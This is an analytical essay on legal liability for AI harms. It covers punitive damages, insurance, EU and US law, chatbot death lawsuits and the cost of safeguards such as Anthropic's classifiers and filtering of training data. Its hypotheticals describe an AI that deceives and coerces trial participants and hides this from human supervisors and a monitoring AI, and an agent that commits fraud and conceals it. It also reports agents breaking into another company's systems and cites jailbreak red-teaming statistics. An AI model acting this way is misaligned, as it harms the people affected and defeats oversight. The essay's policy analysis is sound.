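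In his example, an AI system is running a clinical trial for a risky drug and can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system monitoring it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. That amount is split among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million as well as compensation.

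Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of AI could prove. They are also reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation, and in this case the ratio would be 200 to 1. State courts and legislatures can change both rules.

The calculation also depends on how often dangerous systems produce near misses that reach court. If only one in ten systems as dangerous as this one does, a developer deciding whether to deploy expects to pay a tenth of $2 billion, and so bears a tenth of the risk it creates. To make it bear the whole risk, the award would have to be $20 billion, which many developers couldn't pay. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if developers are confident there will be no near misses, and that the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect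 either problem. But a system able to hide its aims until it could do serious damage would present both, and such a system is one of the dangers that most concern alignment researchers.

Juries would also need a way to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, if only implicitly, and before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can learn from the failure that led to the case. He has encouraged technical safety researchers to develop better estimation methods. Without such methods, the $2 billion in his example would be little more than a guess, so the reform depends on technical work that few people have yet done.

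### Choosing not to know

Liability gives a company a reason not to test for risks, because claimants can use the results against it. Ramakrishnan notes that the same problem arises in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. But makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods also face agencies that can require tests, demand reports and order recalls, which partly offsets this incentive. AI developers in the United States face no comparable regime. The public also relies unusually heavily on these companies to find the risks, because so much of the expertise is inside them and some of the gravest risks are still poorly understood.

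Liability can tempt a developer not to study its own model's flaws, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a flaw causes $1 million of harm a year. Without an internal study, victims can prove the cause in a quarter of cases, so the developer expects to pay $250,000. A study would lead to a fix that prevents 40% of the harm, but its records would let victims prove the cause in three-quarters of the remaining cases. The developer would then expect to pay $450,000. The study would therefore reduce harm to the public by $400,000 a year but leave the developer $200,000 worse off, before counting the cost of the study and the fix.

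These figures hold under both strict liability and negligence. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that strict liability might help, because claimants would no longer need a developer's records to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan, writing alone in 2026, argues that it would be a partial solution at best and might make the problem worse. Records of known dangers would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for suffering, and evidence that the model caused the harm would become more valuable to claimants, because causation would be most of what they had to prove.

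He gives the example of a developer deciding how to release a model that criminals might misuse. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers and sells access, it will have logs showing who used the model for an attack. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims will struggle to show which model the attacker used. Either liability rule therefore gives the developer a reason to publish the model, which is the more dangerous choice. Under negligence, a jury might hold that choice against the developer, but under strict liability nothing offsets the incentive.

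Legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, or provide that such work counts as evidence of care, as Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest. Ramakrishnan would consider extra damages against a developer that wrongfully injured someone and had either not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident or not employed independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors who had not employed such experts could have to pay personally.

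In the example, suppose the law tripled damages for a developer that hadn't investigated. Its expected payment without the study would rise from $250,000 to $750,000, and the study would become the cheaper choice, with $300,000 a year to spare for carrying it out and making the fix. But the penalty applies only after someone has sued successfully, which is less likely when the developer knows little about its own model. The developer could therefore escape the penalty because it hadn't investigated. A regulator that requires the study in advance doesn't have to wait for a claimant to win.

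### Gambling when ruin is near

Ramakrishnan's other objection concerns a developer that has already caused a disaster and is waiting for the judgment. Suppose it has $5 billion and will owe $8 billion in two years. If it carries on cautiously, the claimants will take everything. It could instead rush out a new model, with a 10% chance of a $10 billion profit and a 30% chance of a second accident it couldn't pay for.

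A developer with no debts would refuse, because its expected gain would be $1 billion and its expected loss would be $1.5 billion of its own money. The indebted developer has a 10% chance of ending up with $7 billion, and otherwise it ends up with nothing, just as it would if it were cautious. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan worries about it in AI because developers are already racing to build systems far more capable than people, and one in financial distress might race faster.

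Ramakrishnan thinks the danger is smaller under a negligence rule, because the developer might still win the first case and because reckless behaviour in the meantime could turn the jury against it. A government bailout wouldn't remove the danger, since the executives making the decision could still expect to lose their money and position. Insurance would help more. If an insurer pays the $8 billion, the developer keeps its $5 billion and again has a reason to refuse the gamble. But insurance works only up to the policy's limit, and the harms that worry Ramakrishnan most are larger than any policy is likely to cover.

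### Insurers as safety regulators

Weil presents his proposal for compulsory insurance mainly as a reply to the worry about reckless optimists. A developer that dismissed the risk would still have to persuade a more cautious company to insure it, and would start paying for the risk as soon as it deployed. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, also treats this kind of insurance as a possible solution to another problem: some injurers can't pay for the harm they cause, which economists call the "judgment-proof problem".

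Insurance doesn't replace liability, because a company that nobody can sue has little reason to buy cover. In its comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law & AI (2025) argues that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they create.

Whether insurance improves safety depends on what the insurer can observe. In the $50 million example, a developer without the safeguard causes $1 million of expected harm a year and one with it causes $0.2 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart, and thinks each equally likely, will charge both about $0.6 million. Installing the safeguard then saves the developer nothing, so a company that would have bought it while uninsured may go without it once insured. With a reliable test of whether the safeguard works, the insurer can charge the two developers different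 premiums, and the safeguard again saves the developer $0.8 million a year.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will get that far, because they struggled to price the risk of cyberattacks. Companies concealed most attacks, so insurers had little data, and what they had went out of date as attackers changed their methods. An unexpected wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. Most insurers assessed security through long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they feared losing customers if they asked for anything more intrusive. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less.

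Insurers also struggled to learn from the claims they paid. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the information came out in court. Ramakrishnan describes the same incentive not to know. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to help AI companies reduce their legal exposure, perhaps by requiring symbolic safeguards, without making the systems much safer. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to provide data.

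Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful about the same history. It argues that nervous cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone) standard across industry in the 2010s. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but complain that insurers often lacked good evidence about which controls reduced losses. So insurers can probably spread a safeguard that experts already trust, but they are less likely to discover which of several AI safeguards deserves that trust.

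In 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Most of the affected businesses use AI rather than develop it, but the exclusions suggest that developers would struggle to find cover for catastrophic harm. Weil intends his insurance requirement to stop developers that can't show their systems are safe. But insurers that can't measure the risk at all would refuse careful developers too, and compulsory insurance would then in effect ban everyone except companies rich enough to insure themselves.

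### Centrepiece or gap-filler

In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that if they had to choose between regulation and tort law for advanced AI, they should probably choose regulation, but they wanted both. Courts can respond to a new danger without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and a company will find it harder to influence judges in many states than a single regulator. Courts also treat breach of a safety rule as powerful evidence of negligence, so lawsuits can help enforce the rules where an agency has trouble detecting breaches itself.

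Weil's reply in August accepted that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms, but he thought his reforms could correct that. He doubted that officials could set technical rules at the right level of strictness. He also rejected the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which his opponents had mentioned as a precedent. The act requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and limits their liability beyond it. He argued that this limit may be tolerable for nuclear power because engineers know how to run a reactor safely. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves.

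He conceded that American liability doesn't bind developers abroad and would lose much of its force if a government took over AI development. He would accept some security rules, with government help, because a company may be unable to keep out another country's hackers no matter how much it would have to pay for failing. He also thought publishing powerful models might need direct regulation.

Ramakrishnan has since come to disagree with him more. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that regulation of AI might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In his 2026 article he writes that they are now emerging, and that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and to give officials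 or independent experts the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

This conclusion is compatible with much of Weil's case. Weil's criticism of regulators applies mainly to rules that prescribe particular safeguards, because an agency has to know which safeguards work to write them. An agency needs to know less to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, report what they find and admit outside experts, and these requirements produce information that courts and insurers also need. Liability can then work as Weil expects for harms that a developer can pay for, with the company choosing its own safeguards. The figures above give little reason to rely on liability alone for harms that would bankrupt the developer, and a regulator may have to set a minimum level of precaution for these, even though it will sometimes choose the wrong level.

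### The law in October 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and lets an injured person recover from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The claimant must still show that the product was defective, so the directive is narrower than the liability Weil wants. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when the claimant shows that this is likely. Courts also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so advance regulation makes these claims easier to win. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose database someone else's model has entered cannot.

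A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that a careless AI company had caused an injury. The European Commission withdrew it, and Tech Policy Press reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision.

In the United States, according to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. California has added a statute that prevents defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously, and another that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Bills in Michigan and Florida would give minors similar rights. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under product liability principles, and the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, with enforcement by the Federal Trade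 Commission. A duty only to users would not protect the strangers Weil's argument is about.

California's main statute on the most advanced models, S.B. 53, relies on disclosure, requiring large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a bill that relied more on liability. Schwarcz and Wolff approve of the reporting requirement because it could give insurers the kind of data they lacked for cyberattacks. They also note that the statute caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. For a large developer, a penalty of that size adds almost nothing to the threat of a lawsuit.

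Rhode Island's S.B. 358, a bill that Weil helped design, comes closer to strict liability. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals identities and hides what it has done. The user has no way of knowing, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented it. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort had a person done it, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended or could have foreseen that conduct. If the tort depends on a state of mind, the court would presume the state of mind it would infer if a person had acted the same way, unless the developer showed otherwise.

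Congress could also stop states from passing such laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on a wide range of state AI regulation, which Weil warned would eliminate the states' emerging liability rules without replacing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

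## What lawsuits over chatbots have changed

Since October 2024, families in several states have sued AI companies over deaths and injuries they blame on chatbots. These cases come closest so far to testing whether liability produces safeguards without a regulator. The families say particular safeguards were missing, and the companies have since added some of them. But the companies were also under pressure from the press, legislators and regulators.

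### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk with chatbots that imitate fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using it. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Google had rehired the founders two months earlier as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

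In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. When deciding such a request, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The judge let most of the claims go ahead. The company had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all the claims because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

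She also ruled that the app was a product under product liability law, but only for Garcia's complaints about its design. Garcia had alleged that the app didn't confirm users' ages, lacked ways to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms. Engineers could change all of these. Because courts rarely treat words and ideas as products, the ruling gave later claimants a reason to build their cases around missing safeguards.

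In her claim against Google, Garcia alleged that its employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier model that Character.AI's founders built there, and that Google had refused to release it in 2021 on safety grounds. The judge held that this research, if the allegations were true, could support the inference that Google knew Character.AI's product was defective. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages companies from investigating risks, and in this case Google's own research helped keep it in the lawsuit even though it had allegedly acted on that research by holding back the model.

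Character.AI asked for permission to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, published by FIRE, a free-speech group that supported the request. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public when CNN reported the agreement (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Because the case settled, no jury decided which safeguards a reasonably careful company would have had.

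### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court on 26 August 2025, concerns the death of a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT. By mid-November lawyers were asking the courts to handle it together with seven similar cases. Five of the eight involved deaths, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of those who died as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In February 2026 the San Francisco court ordered that the cases, by then twelve, be handled together.

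The claimants allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to please and agree with its users and released it without adequate safety testing. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and that product liability traditionally doesn't apply to services. The Florida ruling doesn't bind California's courts, so the claimants still have to persuade those courts that product liability applies to ChatGPT. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

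One of the later cases concerns a woman killed by a ChatGPT user. Her son killed her and then himself in August 2025, and their estates are suing OpenAI separately, both claiming that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge made a procedural ruling allowing the son's case to continue alongside the mother's, which is in state court. The mother's case is closer to Weil's argument about strangers, because the person using ChatGPT was someone else.

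State governments are suing as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. A company can respond to that charge by making its products safer or by claiming less about their safety.

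### What the companies changed, and when

The table sets the main legal events beside the safety changes and the other pressures on the companies.

| Date | In court | Safety change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | – | Character.AI's app is no longer rated as suitable from age 12 | – |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | – | Press coverage of the case |
| May 2025 | Judge allows most of Garcia's claims | – | – |
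| August 2025 | Raine case begins against OpenAI | – | Press coverage of the case |
| September 2025 | Another family sues Character.AI in Colorado | OpenAI releases parental controls | Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into companion chatbots; Senate hearing |
| October 2025 | – | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | California enacts a law on companion chatbots |
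| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle five cases; Kentucky sues Character.AI | – | – |

Character.AI's limit is the more drastic of the two main changes. It stops users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with the chatbots, so the company needs some way to tell users' ages. Most of the cost is probably lost business. The company loses the attention and subscriptions of teenagers who leave (the premium version cost $9.99 a month), and an age check will wrongly turn away some adults.

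OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Because nothing changes for families that don't use them, the controls lose OpenAI much less business but also protect fewer people. They do nothing for adults, who were three of the five people whose deaths were at issue in the first eight cases.

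A suit filed in October 2026 concerns a 15-year-old who died that April, seven months after the controls appeared. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, the family needed a crisis response that didn't require the parents to do anything beforehand.

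It is hard to measure whether any of these safeguards prevents injuries. OpenAI has published results from its own tests of how its models answer people in distress, but these tests don't measure what happens to users. Counting injuries is difficult even for a large service. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users. Suppose the chatbot contributes to a serious injury in one user per million each year, and a new safeguard prevents half of these injuries. The yearly count should fall from 20 to 10, but chance alone can easily move a count of 20 by four or five, so a single year's figures would be suggestive at best. Investigators would also miss many cases. According to Garcia's complaint, her son's therapist didn't know he was using the app and blamed social media.

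### Liability, publicity or new laws

OpenAI announced its parental controls on 2 September 2025, a week after the Raine filing. It could hardly have designed them in a week, so some of the work had probably begun earlier. The lawsuit may have determined when OpenAI announced the controls, and perhaps how much they covered, but it is unlikely to be the only reason they exist.

Character.AI announced its biggest change, the limit on minors, in October 2025, a year after the Garcia filing. If the company had feared only damages, it should have become much more worried in May 2025, when the judge let the case proceed. Five months is a plausible delay for a change that drives away customers, but the announcement also came within weeks of the federal inquiry, the California law and the Senate hearing, at which Garcia (2025) testified. To separate these causes, we would need to know what Character.AI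 would have done in October if the judge had dismissed the case in May, leaving the publicity about the death but little prospect of paying damages.

The app's age rating changed two months before Garcia sued. Liability could still have caused the change, since it is supposed to influence companies through the lawsuits they expect, and a company that knew of a death might tighten its age limit because it foresaw one. But it might equally have done so to satisfy an app store or a business partner. Because liability could explain safety changes made before, during or after a suit, the timing of any one change is little evidence that liability caused it.

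The lawsuits also contributed to the other pressures. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the suits prompted California politicians to pass new bills on chatbot safety, and Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* links the limit on minors to the uproar over Garcia's case. A complaint puts private conversations on the public record and names a family and a company that reporters and legislators can cite. The right to sue may therefore have led to the safeguards even if the companies never worried much about damages. California's law also lets injured people sue, so part of the legislative response was to add liability.

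It still matters whether companies acted because of expected damages or public anger. If they respond to expected damages, liability should also improve safety where the victims are obscure and the harm attracts little attention, such as money lost to an AI agent's mistakes. If they respond mainly to public anger, liability will improve safety less in those cases. Better evidence would come from companies that faced large claims and almost no press coverage, or from companies that faced the same coverage in countries where families can't easily sue.

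Some evidence also suggests that deterrence is incomplete. Google had been a defendant in Garcia's case from the start, so it had two years' notice that families might sue over chatbots and suicide. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported a suit over a 13-year-old's conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot. The allegations may prove wrong, and a single case can't show how many injuries Google's safeguards prevented.

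The lawsuits probably led companies to introduce safeguards sooner, largely by attracting attention, with the threat of damages adding an unknown amount. This partly supports the claim that liability creates demand for safeguards. It is weaker evidence that liability can do so without regulation, because legislators and regulators were already involved when the largest changes came.

### When the defendant runs out of money

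Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The lawsuits were only part of the trouble, as the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Staff and computing cost far more than advertising and subscriptions brought in, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report based on Reuters. But the litigation and regulatory risk had also frightened off potential buyers and investors, according to court filings described in *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026), a Russian news report. Other startups that depend on outside money may worry more about losing buyers and investors than about a distant verdict.

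The outcome looks worse for the claimants. Disney had already hired 66 of Character.ai's 86 employees, and expects to pay them $180 million over three years. It then offered $20 million for a licence to the company's technology, including its content moderation and age estimation systems. A new company agreed to pay $24.7 million in cash for the app, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. If a judge approves both sales, everyone with a claim on Character.ai will share $44.7 million, about a quarter of what Disney expects to pay the staff.

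Under the draft court order, the lawsuits stay with the old company, so its people and technology can move to new owners while the families pursue what is left. Courts can limit this. The bankruptcy judge put off deciding whether to approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, and the Florida judge had let Garcia's claims proceed against Google as well as the startup. Even so, a founder who expects a larger company to hire them away has less to fear from a judgment against the startup.

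Character.ai's safeguards may remain in place after its bankruptcy. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the chief executive says the buyer is committed to the same safety standards, though this commitment is voluntary. The buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18, after state attorneys general opposed the sale of user data.

### Rare and very large harms

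Character.AI announced the limit on minors twenty months after the death in Garcia's case. Injuries of this kind recur, so a late safeguard can still protect other people. If an AI system causes a single enormous disaster, a safeguard added twenty months later doesn't help the victims, and the developer probably can't compensate them.

The chatbot cases are also unusually easy to bring. The conversations are saved in writing, the family knows which company made the chatbot, and each claim is small enough for a large developer to pay. Lawyers can reuse work from one case in another, and one firm represented the families in all five cases that Character.AI settled. People harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered disease may have none of these advantages.

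The Florida judge's reasoning about duty rests on the general duty of care towards people foreseeably put at risk, so it isn't limited to cases involving suicide or children. It could help someone who sued after a smaller accident with a more dangerous system, but it doesn't give anyone a claim before an accident happens.

The state lawsuits of October 2026 come closest to such a claim. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Iowa also sues separately over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state can bring such a case without a bereaved family as plaintiff, so it could in principle hold a developer responsible for a near miss. But the states are relying partly on OpenAI's disclosures, so if Iowa wins, other developers will have a reason to disclose less about their near misses unless a regulator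 requires them to report.

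## What safeguards cost and who adopts them

In the $50 million example, the safeguard had a single yearly cost, which fell from $3 million to $0.3 million. The burden of a real safeguard is harder to put in one figure because it includes computing power, salaries, time and annoyed customers, which are measured in different units. Researchers have published figures for a few safeguards, and some of these have fallen a lot. Whether that makes standards easier to meet depends on what the figures leave out and on whether other developers adopt a safeguard once its burden is small.

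### The parts of the safety tax

Extra computing is the easiest part of a safeguard's cost to measure. Many safeguards run a second model alongside the main one, which takes more chips and electricity for every request. A developer can take a random sample of real requests, estimate the cost of answering them with the main model, and express the safeguard's cost as a percentage of that. The same safeguard therefore adds a smaller percentage when the main model is more expensive to run.

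A safeguard can also slow responses down. Users notice how long they wait for the first word and whether the rest follows steadily. If a filter has to check a whole answer before releasing it, the user sees nothing until the model has finished generating it.

A developer can estimate how many requests a safeguard wrongly refuses by comparing refusals with and without it on the same traffic. This slightly overstates the number, because some of the extra refusals will be correct. The average can also hide a much higher rate of wrong refusals for a small group of users. For example, if a safeguard wrongly refuses 0.4% of all conversations, and all of these are among the 2% that concern chemistry, it wrongly refuses one in five chemistry conversations.

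Published figures seldom include staff time, though the number of authors on a paper and the hours of outside testing give a rough idea of it. The cost of delay is even harder to estimate because it depends on what the developer would have earned in the meantime. If a new model would bring in $2 million of profit a day, holding it back for two weeks of tests costs up to $28 million, which could exceed everything else on the list. The cost could be lower because some customers will buy two weeks later, and the developer may be able to run the tests while it finishes other work.

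### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built two filters, called classifiers, to stop Anthropic's model Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They first wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow it to explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. The team then had a language model write example requests and answers to fit the rules, varied these by translating and paraphrasing them, and trained the classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears, updating its score after every token (a word or part of a word). This lets it cut off a harmful answer partway without making other users wait for a full answer to be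 checked.

The main target was universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. They mattered because someone without training who wanted to make a weapon would need correct answers to many questions.

The team invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work, nobody obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product.

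An improved version with smaller classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. On a set of automated attacks that were not in the classifiers' training data, the success rate fell from 86% to under 5%.

The 183 people never attacked the system that produced these low figures. The 0.38 points also apply only to rules about chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the broader rules from the human test, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), distinguishes the two versions, but anyone who quotes the thousands of hours of testing together with the 0.38 points is combining results from different systems. Anthropic has since reported that one universal jailbreak turned up in a bug-bounty programme.

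A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a cheaper successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had found that some harmful exchanges looked harmless when the classifiers read the request and the answer separately, so they trained a single classifier to read both together. The single classifier was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

They recovered the money by checking most traffic with something cheaper and sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. The cost of such a cascade is

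$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the cheap check, $c_2$ the cost of the expensive one and $e$ the share of exchanges that go on to it. In the first cascade, the cheap check cost a third as much as the expensive one, and about 10% of traffic went on. If we set $c_2$ at 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The cheap check can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second look and not to a refusal.

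The final version replaced the first check with a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange seems. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one of Google's Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. With $c_1$ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic going on to the second classifier, the total falls from 0.43 to 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving they report.

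| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The fall in computation is large, and the cascade formula accounts for much of it. The other two improvements are less certain. Anthropic says that wrongful refusals fell by 87%, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. Between the more similar systems in the table, the fall is about a third. The single classifier and the first cascade refused even less.

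Testers found only one weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts, but this is very little evidence that it is more robust than the earlier design. If it were no better, they would have expected to find between three and four, and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of testing, but experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. All 29 authors work at Anthropic, though they thank the British and American governments' AI testing bodies for attacking various versions.

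### What the saving is worth

Anthropic puts the successor's overhead at roughly 1% on the traffic of one of its larger models, Claude Opus 4.0. A service that spends $100 million a year on running its model would have paid $23.7 million a year for the 2025 classifiers, but would pay about $1 million for the new ones. At the lower cost, a court would find it much easier to call leaving them out negligent. Part of the difference may come from measuring the two overheads against different models, but 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%, so the two sources roughly agree.

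Wrongful refusals cost much less than the computing unless they drive customers away. If the same service takes in $200 million a year, wrongly refuses 0.38% of conversations and loses the revenue from each, it loses $760,000 a year. Each refusal would have to cost about 31 times the conversation's revenue for refusals to cost as much as the computing did in 2025.

The research also cost money. If all 29 authors had spent a full year on the successor at $1 million each, the service would take about 15 months to recover the $29 million. A competitor that read the paper could get much of the saving for far less. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of the 2025 paper to protect the system from attackers, which also leaves other developers with more to work out. A company that only rents access to someone else's model can't train a probe because it can't see the activations.

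### Filtering the training data

Classifiers protect a model only while the developer runs it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download the model, run it without the classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods meant to resist such retraining usually failed within a few hundred training steps. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, instead tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

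Their filter also works as a cascade. A simple program searches every document for keywords associated with biological threats and keeps those with fewer than two, about 92% of the collection. A small classifier checks the rest and discards any it labels dangerous. In one version, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search had flagged, including harmless biology.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, and tested them with biology questions that relate to weapons but are not dangerous in themselves. When the questions came without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects. The filtered models still resisted relearning the removed material after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of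 similar text.

Filtering used 0.83% as much computing as training did. It took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia chips, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. The percentage should be lower for larger models, because the filter processes each document once regardless of the size of the model trained on it. Training a model ten times the size on the same text takes about ten times the computing, which would bring the percentage below 0.1%.

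But a developer has to pay for this before training begins, and filtering an existing model would mean retraining it from the start. Filtering also removes knowledge that honest biologists want. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers who keep their weights private could let trusted users look the material up in a separate database. That would not help where a skill is central to the product. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that the coding ability customers pay for is also useful in cyberattacks, so a developer can hardly remove it.

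The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied with the question. Another technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of such topics, reduced this problem, but all the defences failed when an attacker both retrained the model and gave it the information. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can already find the information may not gain much from the model. Their models were small, and multiple-choice questions test what a model knows about biology, not whether it could help someone in a laboratory.

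### Cheap measures that others might copy

Karnofsky's case for working at a leading AI company depends on costs falling in this way. He has an obvious interest in making that case, since he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage to its president. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes taking an idea that might make models safer, finding a hundred ways it breaks or costs too much, and fixing them one by one. The result is a version that barely affects the company's ability to compete, and other companies can then copy it. He compares this to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal.

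He cares so much about making safeguards cheap because he doesn't think most developers secretly want to slow down. Many of them don't believe in the risks, he says, and would be delighted if a cautious competitor dropped out. Such a company won't voluntarily pay a large safety tax, but it might pay a small one to avoid bad publicity or attract staff. He also thinks a safety tax can partly offset its own cost, because some of the best researchers want to work at companies that pay it. He accepts that fiercer competition might remove this advantage.

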